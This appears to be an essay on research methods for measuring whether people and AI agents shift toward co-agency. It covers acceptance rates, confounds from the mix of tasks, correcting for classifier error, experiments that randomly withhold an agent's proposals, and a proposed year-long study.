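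Acceptance rates seem more promising, because a suggestion can be about the goal. In *Thinking in Graphs with CoMAP*, Li and Jiang (2026) tested CoMAP, a tool for designing school projects in which students investigate a real-world problem. The teacher and the AI share a canvas of cards for things like learning objectives, activities and assessments, with arrows showing how they connect. Thirty educators each designed one project with CoMAP and another with an ordinary chatbot and a separate document, and half of them used the chatbot first.

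With CoMAP, participants accepted 76 percent of the AI's suggestions and modified them 40 percent of the time. Li and Jiang interpret this as a high degree of collaborative control. One participant felt "in the driver's seat", and another said, "We were building it together." Participants also rated CoMAP higher than the chatbot on a set of questions about collaboration, including whether the tool felt like an active collaborator.

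If the 40 percent refers to accepted suggestions, then out of every 100 suggestions, participants rejected 24, modified about 30 and took about 46 unchanged. At least three kinds of relationship could produce these numbers:

- **Assistance:** the teacher knows what the project should be and asks for details. Many are fine, and some need adjusting to the school.
- **Co-agency:** the AI proposes a different project, the teacher reshapes it, and the AI's later suggestions build on the teacher's version.
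- **Human withdrawal:** the teacher accepts whatever looks polished and changes a few words so that it feels like their own.

The rate also gives every suggestion the same weight. Li and Jiang observed that participants typically began with a vague idea and chose among project angles that the AI offered. Accepting one of those angles could settle more about the project than many later acceptances combined. Some participants gave the AI very specific instructions, while others left more to it by asking questions like "What should I design next?", and a single acceptance rate doesn't distinguish between them.

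I think the details of the study point to assistance rather than co-agency. The researchers had set the topics (the history of foreign food crops, and care for an ageing population), and the AI acted only when a participant wrote to it or clicked on a card. The designers had instructed it to finish by offering next steps, so even those suggestions answered a standing request. Sessions lasted about 13 minutes on average, which is too short to show a lasting pattern.

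Acceptance rates can also miss influence, because people react to suggestions that they reject. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote a short text about whether social media is good for society. In 462 sessions, the writer had no AI. In the rest, the writer had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue either for or against social media. Writers with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it, on average. Even after the researchers controlled for this accepted text, the assistant's suggestions predicted which topics people wrote about.

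Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar assistant. Some had rejected a suggestion and then written an argument against it, so the suggestion had still determined what they wrote about. The writers generally felt in control because they could always change the text. One doubted that the AI had influenced them at all, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". A neutral assistant would probably have less effect than these one-sided ones, but neither the acceptance rate nor the writers' own accounts would reliably measure that effect.

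Comparing a finished text with the AI's suggestion can reveal the AI's influence only if there is a baseline, because people writing about the same question tend to say similar things anyway. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote with and without seeing an AI's suggestion. On one measure of similarity in meaning to the suggestion, texts by people who had seen it scored 0.676, while texts by people who hadn't scored 0.642. The difference could be chance.

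### When only the mix of tasks changes

Suppose an AI makes 20 percent of the planning decisions in coding and 50 percent in writing documents. If 80 percent of the work is coding, its average share is:

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26 percent

A year later, coding and documents each make up half of the work:

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 35 percent

The AI's share of planning has risen by 9 points, although people work with it exactly as before in both kinds of task. A report giving only the two averages would seem to show a shift.

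The mix of work can change substantially within months. In Anthropic's coding study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent in seven months, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10 to 20 percent. An average over all sessions could therefore move just because the mix of work changed.

Calculating the new average with the old mix of tasks removes the effect of the change in mix. Suppose the AI's share had also risen within each kind of task, to 24 percent in coding and 54 percent in documents. The new average would be 39 percent, a rise of 13 points. With the old mix, it would be 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 54 = 30 percent, a rise of 4 points. So 4 of the 13 points come from a change in how people work with the AI, and the other 9 come from the change in mix.

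This only works if the categories are narrow enough. "Documents" could shift from meeting minutes to strategy papers, and the same problem would reappear within the category. The change of mix may also be interesting in itself, since people may be bringing more documents to the AI because they want its help with planning. But showing that the AI has gained influence over the same work requires different evidence.

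### Correcting a classifier

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of sessions, so researchers would probably use a language model to label the partnerships. Suppose it labels 10 percent of sessions as partnerships. To estimate the true share, researchers also need the model's sensitivity, which is the share of real partnerships it labels correctly (say 0.8), and its specificity, which is the share of other sessions it correctly leaves out (say 0.95).

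Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the true share of partnerships is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7 percent. Out of 1,000 sessions, about 67 are partnerships, and the classifier finds 53 of them. It also wrongly labels 47 of the other 933 as partnerships, so nearly half of the sessions a researcher would pull out to study are mislabeled.

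When a category is rare, mislabeling ordinary sessions distorts the estimated rate most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows the same effect for content that breaks a platform's rules. If the sensitivity were 0.9 instead of 0.8, the corrected rate would fall only from 6.7 to 5.9 percent. If the specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, it would fall to zero, because false labels alone would account for the whole 10 percent.

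The sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, based on hand-labelled sessions. With 100 hand-labelled partnerships and 100 other sessions, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to about 11 percent, however many sessions the classifier labels. With 1,000 of each, the interval narrows to between about 5 and 8 percent. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so in this case labelling more ordinary sessions would be more efficient than searching for more partnerships.

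A new AI model can also change how well the classifier works. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when researchers check a classifier on one model's answers and reuse the resulting correction for another's. In one test on biology questions, the corrected results favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

The same thing could produce a false shift to co-agency. Suppose a new model often writes "Shall we try this together?", and this lowers the classifier's specificity from 0.95 to 0.92. If the true rate is still 6.7 percent, the classifier now labels 12.8 percent of sessions as partnerships. Correcting for error with the old specificity gives 10.4 percent, so partnership seems to have grown by more than half when only the agent's wording has changed. Researchers therefore need new hand-labelled sessions for every model they compare.

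No correction helps if the label is badly defined. The Human Agency Scale's "equal partnership", for example, depends partly on performance that a transcript can't show. A usable label would depend only on things a reader can find in the session, such as a proposal to change the goal, a reply and a revised proposal.

### Withholding proposals at random

Even a perfect record of who proposed what can't show what the person would have done without the agent's proposals. The ecologist might have dropped six rivers anyway after looking at the budget. An experiment can address this by randomly withholding half of an agent's unsolicited proposals and comparing the final goals.

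An experiment could use 400 proposals that an agent makes, without being asked, to change the goals of various projects. Each time the agent makes one, the software shows it to the person or withholds it, with equal probability. When the projects end, judges who don't know which proposals were shown check whether each final goal includes the proposed change.

| | Shown | Held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
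| Proposals | 200 | 200 |
| Final goal includes the change | 60 | 24 |
| Share | 30% | 12% |

The proposals raised the chance of a change by 18 percentage points. Of the 60 changes that followed a proposal, about 24 would have happened anyway, so about 36 were due to the agent. If the two shares had both been 30 percent, the agent would have been good at predicting what people were about to do but had no measurable influence on their goals.

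The outcome measured has to include the person's goal, not only the finished text. A person can copy whole paragraphs from an agent while pursuing a goal they chose alone, or write every word themselves while pursuing one the agent suggested. Judges should also rate how much each goal changed in any direction. The ecologist rejected the one-year pilot but still changed the survey because of it, and checking only for the pilot would miss that change.

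This borrows from micro-randomised trials, which randomise each person many times instead of once at the start. Health researchers use them to test interventions such as phone reminders. These trials usually measure short-term responses, according to the review *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*. The short-term response to a proposal is whether the person clicks "accept", so a trial of co-agency would have to follow each project to its end.

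People would also contribute unequal amounts of data. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), the system randomly chose one of four review activities after each practice session. Because students started the sessions themselves, some went through more randomisations than others. Heavy users of an agent would similarly receive more proposals than occasional users, and a few of them could determine the result unless the analysis allows for this.

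*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer model because it looks at the final outcome. In its experiments, agents worked through tasks such as handling a shop's customer orders. Each time an agent proposed a relevant action, the system randomly decided, with equal probability, whether to review it first. The paper points out that an intervention changes what the agent does next and how many later chances there are to intervene. The effect of a whole policy therefore can't generally be found by adding up the effects of single interventions.

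An experiment that withholds individual proposals at random can understate the influence of an agent that repeats itself. Suppose an agent makes the same point five times, each proposal has a one-in-two chance of being withheld, and hearing the point once is enough to change the ecologist's mind about the goal. Withholding one proposal then makes a difference only if the other four are also withheld, which happens one time in sixteen. The experiment would give each proposal an average effect of about 6 percentage points, even though the goal would not have changed if the agent had never made the point. To detect the full effect, researchers should also randomise whole projects, so that in some of them the person receives no unasked proposals.

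The software should always deliver warnings about safety or legal problems. When it holds back a proposal, it should note in the agent's memory that the proposal was not delivered. Otherwise, the agent may later refer to a suggestion that the person never saw.

A person's influence on an agent is easier to test, because researchers can copy the agent and rerun it from the same point. They could give 20 copies the ecologist's objection to the pilot and another 20 a neutral reply. If 18 copies drop the pilot after the objection and only 3 do after the neutral reply, the objection had a large effect. The researchers should then try a bad objection, such as one based on a misread budget. If the agent gives in to the good and bad objections equally often, it is obedient and contributes little of its own to the adjustment.

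### Following the same people for a year

A study could combine these methods by following, say, 240 people who plan projects for a living through a year of their ordinary work. Every three months, everyone would also complete a fixed task of similar difficulty. The ordinary work would show what people do with the agent in practice, and the fixed tasks would let researchers distinguish a change in the relationship from a change in the mix of work.

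The fixed tasks need goals that can change. "Plan a survey of insects in this region for €300,000" leaves room for an agent to question the design, while "cut this budget by 8 percent" leaves very little. Each participant would write down the goal and the reasons for it before using the agent and again at the end. Researchers would rotate several versions of the task among participants so that one easy version couldn't create a false trend.

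The study would log every permission setting and every trigger that can start the agent. If a company begins letting its agent message users first in June, a rise in unprompted proposals in July reflects that product change. The change may still lead to co-agency, but the number of proposals alone can't show that it has.

Over a year, the model behind the agent would almost certainly change too. When a new model arrives, researchers could switch a random half of the participants immediately and the other half six weeks later. If the agent's influence on goals rises only in the half that has switched, the new model is the likely cause. If it rises equally in both halves, people may be getting used to working with agents. Either could be a real shift, but they would lead to different predictions.

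Three kinds of measures should stay separate throughout:

- **Behaviour:** changes of goal, the effects of withheld proposals and objections, and repairs.
- **Experience:** whether people feel that they and the agent are a team.
- **Performance:** blind ratings of the finished plans, with some plans by people alone and by the agent alone so that synergy can be calculated.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth et al., 2026) presents two questionnaires about people's experience of working with an AI, tested with 409 people in three studies. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how cooperative a partner seemed during one task, including whether it made its goals clear. The Teaming Perception Scale measures how much the person felt part of a team, and how they saw their own contribution and the AI's support. Both have versions for human partners,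 so a study could compare how people rate an AI agent and a human colleague.

Neither questionnaire can establish who shaped the goal. In one of Attig and colleagues' studies, people played the cooperative card game Hanabi with human and artificial partners. The rules fix the goal, so even a very high teaming score would not be evidence of influence over goals. This is a reason to report the questionnaire scores alongside the behavioural measures and never add the two together.

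The study also needs to test whether people still judge what the agent proposes. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes a suitable method, in which students chose among eight AI suggestions for their writing, four sound and four flawed. Someone who accepts only the four sound suggestions and someone who accepts two of each kind both accept 50 percent, but only the first person is distinguishing sound suggestions from flawed ones. Repeating the test every three months would show whether people are losing this ability or never had it. The flawed suggestions should be placed in the fixed tasks, where they can't damage real work.

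### Which results would mean what

The table shows the pattern each arrangement should produce. Run length is in the last row because it separates assistance from delegation but can't be used to identify the other two arrangements.

| | Assistance | Delegation | Co-agency | Human withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showing the agent's unasked proposals changes final goals | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Often |
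| The person's objections | Change the agent's next step | Come mostly before or after the run | Change the agent's plan, and sometimes draw a counterproposal | Become rare |
| Who repairs misunderstandings | Mostly the person | Often nobody until the end | Both | Mostly the agent, if anyone |
| The person rejects flawed proposals | Usually | Usually, if they review the work | Usually | Seldom |
| Length of runs | Short | Long | Either | Either |

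Co-agency and human withdrawal look the same in the top row, so an experiment on influence can't distinguish them by itself. A company that measured only how often its agent changed people's goals could think its staff were working in partnership with the agent when they had actually given up.

Several results would count against a shift, and researchers should commit to them before the study starts:

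- The agent's share of planning rises overall but stays flat on the fixed tasks.
- Final goals are the same whether people see the agent's proposals or not.
- The agent's influence rises for a month and then returns to its old level.
- Teaming scores rise while all the behavioural measures stay where they were.
- People take up more of the agent's proposals, but they accept flawed ones as readily as sound ones.

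The last of these would be evidence of a change towards human withdrawal rather than co-agency. A finding of no effect also needs careful interpretation, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. With 20 proposals in each group instead of 200, the same shares of 30 and 12 percent would mean about 6 changes against 2, a difference that could well be due to chance.

### Does co-agency need a threshold?

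Someone could object that measuring a shift to co-agency is pointless because co-agency has no threshold. Every part of the definition comes in degrees. An agent might change the goal in one project out of a hundred, or ten, or fifty, and the definition doesn't specify how many are enough. Any threshold would be arbitrary, and whoever chose it could decide in advance whether a shift had happened. A company would set it low if it sold "AI teammates" or high if it was worried about liability.

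The reply is that a study can report a profile and leave out the line. Here is what one might look like for the year-long study:

| | January | December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of unasked proposals on final goals | 4 points | 17 points |
| Valid objections that change the agent's plan | 85% | 83% |
| Misunderstandings that the agent notices first | 10% | 35% |
| Flawed proposals that people reject | 75% | 72% |
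| Teaming score (1 to 6) | 3.1 | 3.0 |

These people and agents are closer to co-agency in December than in January, although nobody has said where co-agency begins. The profile shows that people don't feel any more like a team, which a single score would hide. If the share of flawed proposals that people reject had fallen to 30 percent, the same rise in the top row would look much more like withdrawal.

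Attig and colleagues similarly distinguish how closely a person and an AI work together on one task from how far the AI becomes part of the person's work over time. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a small task every day may come to rely on it heavily, even if no single exchange goes deep. Someone else may work intensely with an agent on one project and never use it again. Asking which of the two has crossed the line into integration would miss this difference.

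I think the reply works, but it leaves some arbitrary choices. Researchers have to decide how large a change is worth reporting, and they should decide before they see the data. They also can't average the rows, because the definition requires both influence and adjustment. An agent that constantly changes people's goals but ignores every objection would get a respectable average without being a co-agent.

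Organisations will sometimes need a threshold anyway, for instance to decide when a second person must review a project. They can set it on whichever row of the profile matches their concern, without deciding whether their staff and agents are partners.
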